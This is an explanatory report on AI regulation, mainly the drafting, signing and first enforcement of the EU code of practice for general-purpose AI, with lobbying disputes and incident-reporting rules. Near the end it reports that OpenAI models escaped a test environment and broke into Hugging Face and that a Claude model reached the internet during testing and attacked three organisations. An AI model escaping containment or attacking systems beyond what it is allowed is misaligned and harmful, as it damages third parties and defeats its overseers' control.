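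On November 24, the FCA added its expectations for AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as payments with little supervision. It wants firms to communicate openly with customers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is addressed to financial firms and also to technology providers and social media platforms, many of which do not need the FCA's permission to operate and have no FCA supervisor. These companies are under much less pressure than a bank to take the guidance seriously. After the Mills Review, the FCA promised to examine within three to six months which activities its rules should cover. Until that coverage changes, the FCA will often influence AI developers mainly through the banks and insurers that buy their models.

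## How the EU code for general-purpose AI was drafted, and who changed it

Unlike the FCA, the EU regulates AI developers directly. Its AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their products. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. A code of practice describes how to meet all these duties. It went through three published drafts in four months, and the companies it covers tried to change each one.

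### Why the EU used a code

European product laws usually rely on harmonised standards, technical rules that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The law presumes that a company following such a standard complies. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains that this would not have worked for general-purpose models because the duties on them were due to apply only a year after the Act took effect, standards take much longer to write, and AI safety was still an immature field. Legislators therefore chose a code, which *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes as a way to help companies comply while standards bodies write the standards.

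The Act sets out four duties for providers of models with systemic risk in only a few lines, so the drafters had a lot to decide. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Following the code gives a company less protection than following one of Ofcom's codes, because the drafters stated that it would not be "conclusive evidence of compliance".

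### Chairs, working groups and provider workshops

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, first leaned towards drafting the code in private. According to CSIS, it opened the process after substantial public and political pressure. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, partly because they had no financial interests in the outcome. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs wrote the text, and the AI Office provided legal advice and organisational support.

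Four working groups discussed the drafts. One covered transparency and copyright, which concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, but only for models that carry systemic risk. The chairs expected the rules for these models to apply to between five and 15 companies.

Around 1,000 people attended the opening session on September 30, 2024. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, 21% came from industry and 4% represented model providers. But the providers also had their own workshops with the AI Office, where they could discuss whether the proposed measures were feasible. CSIS predicted in November 2024 that the "true, unfiltered interactions" would take place in these workshops, making the working groups less relevant.

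Everyone else relied mainly on written comments and working group meetings. The feedback form for the first draft, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), let each organisation reply once, within two weeks. For each measure, respondents chose among four options, from removing it to leaving it roughly as it was. They could explain their choice in up to 2,000 characters in the sections on transparency and copyright, but only 500 in the sections on systemic risk. The form also asked model providers which transparency requirements would cost them the most and which information they would prefer not to publish. The AI Office kept the answers confidential, so outsiders can seldom trace a change to the company or campaign group that asked for it.

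The chairs received 354 replies on the first draft and 336 on the second. They explained most of their changes in short notes in the next draft, in more detail than Ofcom gave in its announcements. The notes referred to groups such as "providers" but did not name organisations. The table shows how three provisions changed.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
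| Published | November 14, 2024 | December 19, 2024 | March 11, 2025 | July 10, 2025 |
| Comments due | November 28 | January 15 | March 30 | None |
| Outside evaluation before release | For all models with systemic risk | Only if the company could not show that the model added no risk, or lacked expertise | For every risk identified, unless the model was similar to a safe one | As in the third draft, but limited to testing the model |
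| Risks every company must assess | Six | Five | Four | Four, plus a required search for others |
| Performance indicators | Planned | Many examples | Dropped | None |

The Act set a deadline of May 2, 2025 for the final text. The third draft came out about a month late and the final text ten weeks late, which left companies 23 days before their duties began on August 2. By comparison, Ofcom had given firms about three months after its final decisions.

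A company that wanted more time to prepare had to work from a draft, which was risky. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the chairs warned that new material might not survive and that even unchanged passages were not settled, since the chairs might not have reached them yet. In the earlier worked example's terms, the probability *q* that a measure would survive was low or unknown, and a comment in the right workshop could change it. A company therefore had much more to gain from shaping the draft than from complying with it early.

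### Independent external evaluation

Companies that test their own models have reasons to interpret the results generously. The first draft therefore called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before a company released any model with systemic risk, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The AI Office or another outside evaluator could carry out the tests. The Act's binding articles do not require this. Recital 114, part of the explanatory text before the articles, mentions outside testing only as an option where appropriate.

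The second draft sharply narrowed the requirement for outside assessment. A company needed an outside assessment only if it judged that it could not provide enough evidence that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or that it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it looked for a qualified assessor in good faith and found none, it could rely on its own tests and explain why.

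The chairs gave their reasons in unusual detail. Providers had told them that there were too few capable evaluators, the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and the measure could become "a de facto pre-approval regime". Some respondents wanted it to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted stricter, compulsory testing. The revision gave providers most of what they wanted, though the chairs presented it as a compromise in line with recital 114.

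The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) largely reversed this by requiring outside assessment for every systemic risk a company had identified, whatever the company's own expertise. The main exemption was for models derived from, or similar to, a model that already counted as safe. To qualify as similar, a model had to score no higher on relevant benchmarks, have no additional capabilities and raise no new risk scenarios. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that criticised much of the draft, welcomed the change because providers would find it harder to exempt themselves.

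Providers won some smaller concessions in the same draft. The chairs delayed the evaluation requirement until November 2025 because respondents still doubted that there were enough evaluators. The chairs also confirmed that a company could reject an evaluator who would not protect its trade secrets, and that it did not have to choose the AI Office as its evaluator.

Industry bodies continued to call outside assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, while interface (2025), a European think tank, continued to argue that strict third-party assessment before release was vital to the code's credibility. The final text, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, kept the requirement but removed the November start date and narrowed the outside team's task from assessing a risk to evaluating the model. The team now has to test,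 for instance, whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but does not have to review the company's wider argument that the risk is acceptable.

A company that releases a cheaper version of its flagship model can skip outside evaluation if the new model scores lower on every relevant benchmark. If it then releases a model that is much better at finding software flaws, it needs outside evaluators for the risk of cyberattacks. It must look for them early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it still finds nobody qualified, it can proceed, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

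One weakness of the exemption is that a company can use any model released before July 10, 2025 as the safe comparison, even if no outsider ever evaluated it, provided the company knows enough about that model and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This weakness matters less as models improve, because a new flagship will usually outscore the old ones. For new flagships, which matter most, the final text is stricter than the second draft and clearer than the first, which left "sufficient" undefined.

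### The list of systemic risks

The code obliges companies to assess certain risks whether or not they think their model poses them. The first draft listed six types, as the law firm Latham & Watkins summarised them:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control of a model
- the automated use of models for AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
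- large-scale discrimination

The second draft had five risk categories, because the chairs moved automated AI research into the category on loss of control, where it has remained. They also narrowed the discrimination category to "large-scale, illegal discrimination" and excluded deliberate misuse. One of their examples was a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to many products that other firms build with it.

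In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", along with privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. A company had to assess one of these risks only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and if the risk was specific to the model's advanced capabilities. The chairs said they wanted the compulsory list to contain only risks of that kind. They called the removed risks serious but thought they were better handled by other laws, including the EU's data protection law, its law on online platforms and the AI Act's own rules for particular uses of AI.

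The chairs did not attribute this decision to anyone's feedback, though in the same note they credited stakeholders with a much smaller change, from the label "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control". Companies may well have asked for the shorter list, but the chairs gave only their legal reasoning in the note.

Companies also disagreed about the list of risks. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, had objected to the selected risks since the first draft, and it did so again in *EU AI Act* when commenting on the third. It wanted developers to concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. On this point, it was closer to the campaigners than to a company that only wanted fewer obligations.

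The final text keeps the four compulsory risks but restores part of what the third draft removed. Every company must now list the risks that its model could pose, working from five broad types that include risks to fundamental rights, and drawing on examples such as discrimination and privacy. It then decides which of those risks are systemic. A company must therefore consider discrimination, but it can still decide that the risk is not systemic because much weaker models discriminate too, so the risk is not specific to its model's most advanced capabilities.

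This choice also determines how much outsiders check, because companies need outside evaluators only for the risks they have identified. A company that rules out discrimination at the start does not need outsiders to test for it before release.

### Performance indicators

The first draft contained no performance indicators, but the AI Office used a form to ask respondents to suggest one for almost every measure. The second draft included many, some of them numerical. One would have had a company check every six months that its safety framework was adequate and that it was following the framework. Others would have given outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a request, and let them publish their findings after 60 days' notice.

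Three months later, the chairs dropped the indicators. They wrote in the third draft that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and told readers not to expect indicators in the final code. In their notes on company governance, they explained that some respondents had read the indicators as compulsory, though the chairs had meant them as examples. They replaced them with a list of existing international standards that a company could follow. Providers had also complained that the regular checks would create a lot of paperwork without making models safer, so the chairs replaced six-monthly evaluations with ones triggered by a significant change.

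Dropping the indicators made the code harder to enforce, because a regulator can check a 30-day limit much more easily than a promise of "adequate" access. However, many of the indicators would have shown very little. One required the company's own checks to "yield a positive result", which a company could achieve by grading itself leniently. Several others measured whether a policy existed, and Edelman's research on employers suggests that firms are good at producing such documents, whatever their effect.

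The final code kept some numbers as ordinary measures. A company must give the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of approving it, and must supply at least five random examples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The code treats 20 business days as long enough for most evaluations. These figures set minimum procedures and don't measure whether a model is safe.

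A company that had started building systems to track the December indicators would have wasted much of that work by March.

### Publication, whistleblowers and security

Some of the most clearly weakened provisions attracted less attention. The second draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, with sensitive details removed. The third draft required publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce risk. The chairs said this fitted the Act better, but acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common in the industry, so the code now required less than many companies were doing voluntarily. The final text lets companies publish summaries, and they don't have to publish even these if their models are similar to safe ones.

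Protection for whistleblowers also shrank. The second draft set out companies' obligations under EU whistleblowing law, including secure reporting channels and deadlines for replying. In the third, companies promised not to retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks, and to tell workers each year about the Office's mailbox if it had one. In the final code, whistleblower protection became part of a measure on promoting a healthy attitude to risk. Existing whistleblowing law still applies, but on the day the code was published, the chairs responsible for its safety chapter called that law's protections limited and asked the Commission to create a dedicated channel for AI cases.

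The final code's security requirement is close to the third draft's, although it looks weaker. The third draft required companies to meet at least the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The final text lets each company set its own goal, but that goal must include protection against insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. RAND describes the attackers that its third level should stop in almost exactly these terms. Because the drafters wrote the description into the code instead of citing the level, companies don't have to depend on a document that RAND could revise.

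The number of safety commitments fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text. The chairs merged many commitments, so the drop overstates how much they removed.

### What the lobbying investigation found

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl published an investigation of how the code was drafted. After interviewing participants and examining lobbying papers, they concluded that large technology companies had used privileged access to weaken the code. Model providers had met the drafters in dedicated workshops, while campaigners, publishers and smaller firms had far fewer chances to speak to them directly.

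The finding about access is convincing. The chairs themselves listed the provider workshops among the main features of the process. Plans for additional workshops for civil society and for firms that build on other companies' models were announced only with the third draft, in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). By then the code no longer included the indicators, and discrimination was off the compulsory list.

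There was also a practical reason for the workshops. Drafters who wanted to know whether a company could test a model during training had to ask people who train models, and few of the other participants had trained one at the largest scale. But the people who had could exaggerate the burden of testing, and no other participants had the data to contradict them.

The investigation cannot show that the lobbying caused the changes. If a company asked for fewer indicators and the next draft had fewer, the chairs might have given in or reached the same view for their own reasons. The interviews and lobbying papers are evidence only of what participants believed about the chairs' motives and what companies wanted. Most of the evidence that would settle the question is in the confidential survey replies and records of the provider workshops. Both groups behind the investigation also campaign against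 corporate influence, so they had reason to look harder for cases where companies got their way.

The history of external evaluation complicates their conclusion. Providers opposed that measure as strongly as any, and the chairs weakened it in December but made it much stricter in March. The chairs probably would not have reversed course if the companies had controlled the process. The investigation also came out ten weeks before the final text, so it could not cover the last round of changes, some of which went against the companies.

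The chairs' own notes are better evidence of what caused some of the changes. In them, the chairs attribute the cut in paperwork to complaints from "many stakeholders, in particular providers", and the second draft's narrower measure on external assessment partly to providers' concerns. It is reasonable to say that the companies' objections influenced those two changes, but their connection to the removal of discrimination is still only a suspicion.

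### Pressure from outside the process, and Meta's refusal

Companies lobbied in writing as well as in workshops. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, welcomed the improved section on transparency but criticized other provisions as overly complex, inflexible and "beyond AI Act requirements". It still described the code as a potentially practical way to show compliance. Companies that expected to sign and wanted better terms usually took this tone.

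Meta took a harder line. In February 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the company would not sign the code as it then stood and called the requirements unworkable. The threat had some force because the code was voluntary and covered few companies. If only five to 15 companies had to meet the systemic risk duties, one refusal would remove 7% to 20% of them. A code that several of them rejected would have had little chance of becoming a de facto standard.

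Bloomberg reported in April that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft code. The letter turned the code into a trade and diplomatic issue, which the independent chairs could not resolve by rewording a measure. The letter's effect is hard to detect, because the code the Commission published in July still included external evaluation, and the main cuts, such as the removal of the indicators, had come in March, before the letter.

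On July 18, eight days after the final text appeared, Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign. He said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also cited a letter in which dozens of large European companies had asked the Commission to pause the Act. He argued that overreach would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and the companies that wanted to build on them.

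Kaplan did not say which measures he meant, so his argument is difficult to test. Uncertainty is also an odd reason to refuse to sign, since the duties in the Act are far vaguer than the code. A company that does not sign still has those duties and must persuade the AI Office in some other way that it meets them. Meta may have refused because it preferred to argue about the Act's meaning case by case rather than commit in advance to someone else's reading of it.

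The concessions in the third draft did not win Meta over. They may have helped persuade other companies, since most of Meta's large American competitors later signed at least part of the code. But it is impossible to know whether those competitors would have signed the December version.

### Too narrow or too broad?

Campaigners and companies both accused the drafters of departing from the Act. The digital rights group CDT pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and that recital 110 mentions bias, discrimination and privacy. On this reading, the chairs had no basis for making those risks optional. Legislators also expressed "great concern" about the code that month. Other campaigners warned that companies elsewhere might copy the shorter list if the code became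 an international model.

The chairs answered with another part of the same definition, under which a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. That is a reasonable legal argument, but the Act only allowed them to remove discrimination from the compulsory list and did not require it. The definition also covers risks that have a significant impact because of a model's reach, and in December the chairs had given the example of a model spreading discrimination through many products. The other laws they cited do not fully replace what they removed. The Act's rules on high-risk uses fall mainly on companies that build or use a particular product, and those companies may be unable to correct a bias in someone else's model.

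The companies' claim that the drafts went beyond the Act was strongest for the measure on publishing safety reports. The Act does not require providers to publish full reports, and the chairs conceded the point when they narrowed that measure. The claim is weaker for external evaluation. The Act's articles do not require it, but they do require evaluation that reflects the "state of the art", and recital 114 mentions outside testing. The chairs could reasonably conclude that a company releasing a model more dangerous than any on the market should not be the only one to test it. Their general reply to the companies was that the code describes one way to comply, and that a company can choose another.

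That answer holds better in law than in practice. If most developers follow the code, the AI Office will get used to judging safety by it, and a company that uses its own method will have more to explain. Parrillo found the same pressure to follow agency guidance in the United States. The companies therefore had good reason to care about the code's wording, even though they were free to reject it.

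### Demands that failed

The companies failed to make external evaluation voluntary, and those that wanted the code abandoned did not succeed. They also lost ground on the definition of "state-of-the-art" methods, which received little public attention. The third draft based the definition partly on "relevant industry consensus", which would have let the largest developers set the level they had to reach. The final text defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, and places it above best practice. "Best practice" still means what providers themselves accept, so companies keep some of the influence that Edelman described. The Ada Lovelace Institute had complained in March that the code drew largely on companies' existing safety practices.

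Campaigners did not get discrimination back onto the compulsory list, outside evaluation for every model, or the publication of full reports. On these points the code is weaker than they could have expected from the first two drafts. They did get the stricter test for exempting a model from outside evaluation and the required search for risks to fundamental rights, although it is not certain that their lobbying produced either change.

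In an appendix to the third draft, the chairs recommended a full review of the code every two years and a faster procedure for emergencies, because a code for AI goes out of date quickly. Hugging Face also considered regular updates essential. When the Commission published the final code, the chairs of the safety chapter were still asking it to present a procedure for updating the text.

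## The EU code for general-purpose AI, from signature to first enforcement

The duties behind the code took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not penalise companies for breaching them until a year later. Most of the largest American developers signed the code, and the AI Office spent that year discussing with them how to apply it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. These incidents led to the first serious attempt to enforce the rules, although lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers testing.

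### What a signature does

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, inform the firms that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, and Article 56 provides for a code to help companies meet both sets of duties. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the rules cover models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The Act currently treats a model as carrying systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many.

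The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for describing a model, and companies must keep the completed form for at least ten years. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect training data and to obey websites' instructions to automated crawlers. The safety and security chapter, by far the longest, applies only to companies whose models carry systemic risk.

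A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it meets its duties. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. A company that does not sign has to meet the same duties by "alternative adequate means".

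Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and only harmonised standards carry a "presumption of conformity", so CSET overstates the benefit of signing when it uses that term. The AI Office could find that a company had followed every measure and still broken the law. But it would then have to explain why a text the Commission had approved was not enough, so a signatory that actually follows the code is probably fairly safe.

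The dates depend on when a company released its model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains:

- Since August 2, 2025, the duties have applied to newly released models.
- Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them.
- By August 2, 2027, providers must bring models released before August 2025 into line.

Developers replace their models so often that the extra time will mostly benefit products that few people still use.

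### What the safety chapter asks a company to do

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a process that a company must complete before releasing a model with systemic risk and repeat when the risks change materially. The main steps of the process are as follows.

1. The company writes a safety framework. For each of the four compulsory risks, the framework defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and says which protections the company will need at each tier.
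2. It identifies the risks of the particular model, describes how each could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case, for example, its tests did not bring out everything the model can do. If the risks are too high, it adds protections and assesses the model again, or holds the model back.
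4. It sends the AI Office a model report containing its reasons for going ahead, its test results and the protections it has put in place.
5. After release, it monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents.

The company sets the tiers itself and decides how much risk is acceptable. It can revise its framework at any time, so CSET is only partly right that defining the tiers in advance prevents a company from changing its tolerance just before a release. But the company has to record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office. If it raised a threshold shortly before its model crossed it, the regulator would have written evidence of the change.

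The framework must also include, for each risk with tiers, the company's estimate of when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers, but it must explain its assumptions. A range as wide as "2027 to 2035" would be almost impossible to prove wrong, but a forecast still gives the AI Office some warning of which dangers a company expects next, which tests of existing models could not easily provide.

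The timetable leaves the AI Office little opportunity to intervene before a release. If a company plans to launch its new flagship model on Monday, June 1, it must have approved its framework by May 18. The model report is due on June 1, but if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later, on June 22. By then, millions of people may have been using the model for three weeks. The AI Office receives the company's reasons for going ahead, but the launch does not need its approval. The company must then update the report at least every six months while the model remains among its most capable. No update is required if the model has not changed, a better one is about to replace it, or it counts as similarly safe to an existing model.

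The deadlines for reporting incidents are much tighter. A company has two days to send a first report after it learns that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Samwald and colleagues specify that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one of a company's reasons for not reporting.

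### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

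Published totals vary because some include xAI and because the Commission adds companies as it confirms their signatures. Companies have also come off the list. In August 2025 it had 26 full signatories, including several very small firms that no longer appear. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, has joined since then. The list does not include reasons for the departures, but the large developers are all still on it, so the drop from 26 to 21 is poor evidence that support for the code is falling.

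For AI safety, the total matters less than which companies signed the safety chapter and have models that fall under it. Most of the 21 are too small to have trained such a model. CSET listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models above the threshold in 2025. Their developers (OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic) all signed the chapter. Meta did not, and no major Chinese developer is on the list.

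By this measure, the safety chapter was almost a de facto standard before any penalty was possible. However, signing is a promise to follow the code, which is much easier than following it. The signatories' actions over the next year are a better test.

### The year without penalties

Very little of what signatories did that year is public. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office's approach during the grace period was very cooperative. Providers could use the time to work out whether the rules applied to them, write the necessary documents and discuss problems with the AI Office.

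Much of this discussion took place in the Signatory Taskforce. The AI Office chairs this group of signatories, which aims to have companies apply the code consistently. The code needs this work because it uses terms such as "appropriate" throughout, and companies could interpret a requirement to forecast future risks in very different ways.

The Taskforce held its fourth meeting on July 17, 2026, about two weeks before the grace period ended. The CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed how information about how people use a model could supplement pre-release tests. On copyright, the office discussed what companies should disclose about their web crawlers. Signatories are also expected to offer rightsholders automatic notifications when this information changes.

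The most important subject was what the AI Office calls marginal-risk clauses, which are passages in a company's safety framework that let it change its approach if competitors release increasingly capable but potentially unsafe models. Suppose a framework says the company will not release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless the model has strong safeguards. A competitor then releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The first company could argue that its own model would now add very little danger, even without strong safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

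The AI Office accepted such clauses in principle but told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. It could arguably have rejected them, because the code's measure on whether to proceed with a model makes no exception for what competitors do. How much this guidance limits their use depends on what counts as "exceptional", which a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to interpret broadly.

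The discussion also shows that companies can continue to shape a code after drafting ends. Consultation on the text had ended in March 2025, but signatories could still discuss with the regulator what it required of them. Campaigners and companies that had not signed took no part in these talks. The Taskforce gives AI developers a formal way to help define compliance, as Edelman's employers did informally. The main difference is that a regulator chairs the meetings.

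The AI Office also held a workshop on what would make an outside evaluator qualified and independent. It reported on the workshop in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Agreed criteria would make it harder for a company to skip outside evaluation by claiming that no qualified evaluator was available.

Companies also revised their safety frameworks during the year, but these revisions are weak evidence that the code changed what they did. Most of the large developers had frameworks before the code, and American states were adopting laws about such frameworks in the same period. A company that updated its framework in early 2026 could have been responding to the code, to state laws, or to the abilities of its newest model.

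### What only the AI Office can see

Outsiders cannot easily check whether signatories follow the code, because the AI Office receives much more information than the public does. The table compares what each receives.

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Model report | Full text, unless national security law prevents it | A summary of results and protections, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
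| Serious incidents | First, interim and final reports | Nothing required |
| Details of the model's design, tests and main safety decisions | On request | Nothing required |
| Training data | The published summary | A summary, which the Act requires |

CSET criticised this arrangement when the code came out, because limited disclosure greatly reduces public scrutiny. There is good reason to keep some of the material private, since a full account of how a company protects its model from theft would help thieves. But the same secrecy covers the company's argument that its model is safe enough to release, and outside researchers could find mistakes in it that the AI Office misses.

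The AI Office depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In November 2026, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They wrote that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used or how its model scored in a test. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, also campaigns for stricter AI rules, but the description of the system is accurate. Under the code, the AI Office receives documents and a few samples of test results. To check them independently, it would have to run its own tests, which it has had the power to do only since August.

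### The first requests for information

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that they apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission can test models, restrict market access, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with revenue above €500 million.

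On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked companies how they met their duties, and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. By then, it had also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models, according to Mätzler.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required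 summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

The copyright requests show that the grace period had limited effect on some companies. The duty to publish a training-data summary had applied to new models for a year, and filling in a form takes little work compared with testing a model for dangerous abilities. Yet many companies had published only sketchy information, and some had published none, as Euractiv had reported earlier. A summary may help authors and publishers sue the company, so for some developers the legal risk of publishing probably outweighed a penalty that could not yet be imposed.

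Virkkunen said that the Commission had not sent safety questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. A cooperative company could therefore avoid a formal request, at least at first. Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". If a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request and can fine the company for ignoring that one.

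### The two incidents and how companies reported them

By August, the AI Office had specific incidents to ask about. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On July 31, two days before the Commission's new powers took effect, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

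OpenAI sent the Commission a serious incident report about Hugging Face. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that it did, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage to property, and does not list cyberattacks separately. The code lists them, sets the five-day deadline, and covers incidents throughout a model's life, including development. A signatory therefore has a much clearer reason to report a break-in during testing than a company that relies on the Act alone. If OpenAI filed its report because of the code, this would be one of the few visible cases in which the code led a company to do more than the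 law clearly required. OpenAI may also have reported because the incident was already public and silence would have looked worse.

A later case was less encouraging. In September, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI may have judged that this one fell below the threshold. But if companies set the threshold themselves, the AI Office will tend to learn from the press about smaller incidents, which could be useful warnings of larger ones.

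The Commission's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, had a similar concern. Its members told Virkkunen in October that leading developers were building more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported.

### From requests to a possible investigation

In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the companies that had received formal requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it considered them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). One subject of the requests was whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of. It is not entirely clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received their first requests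 in October or in the August round.

By late November, the Commission had asked them for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission did not confirm this. On December 6, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not accused either company of breaking the law.

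The AI Office moved quickly, sending its first requests 22 days after it gained the power to do so. By comparison, the ICO took more than four years after its children's code took full effect to fine anyone for conduct after that date. But the AI Office's speed owes a lot to two companies disclosing serious incidents just before its powers began. Without those disclosures, it might have spent the autumn mainly on missing training-data summaries.

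### Does the Act cover testing?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during testing, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers them.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it clearly does not. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, quotes him as saying the law "never envisaged" models escaping during tests. A company puts a model into service by deciding to let people use it, and Scannell considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say an escape has the same effect. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but this seems to mean planned trials outside the laboratory, so it does not fit an accidental escape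 well.

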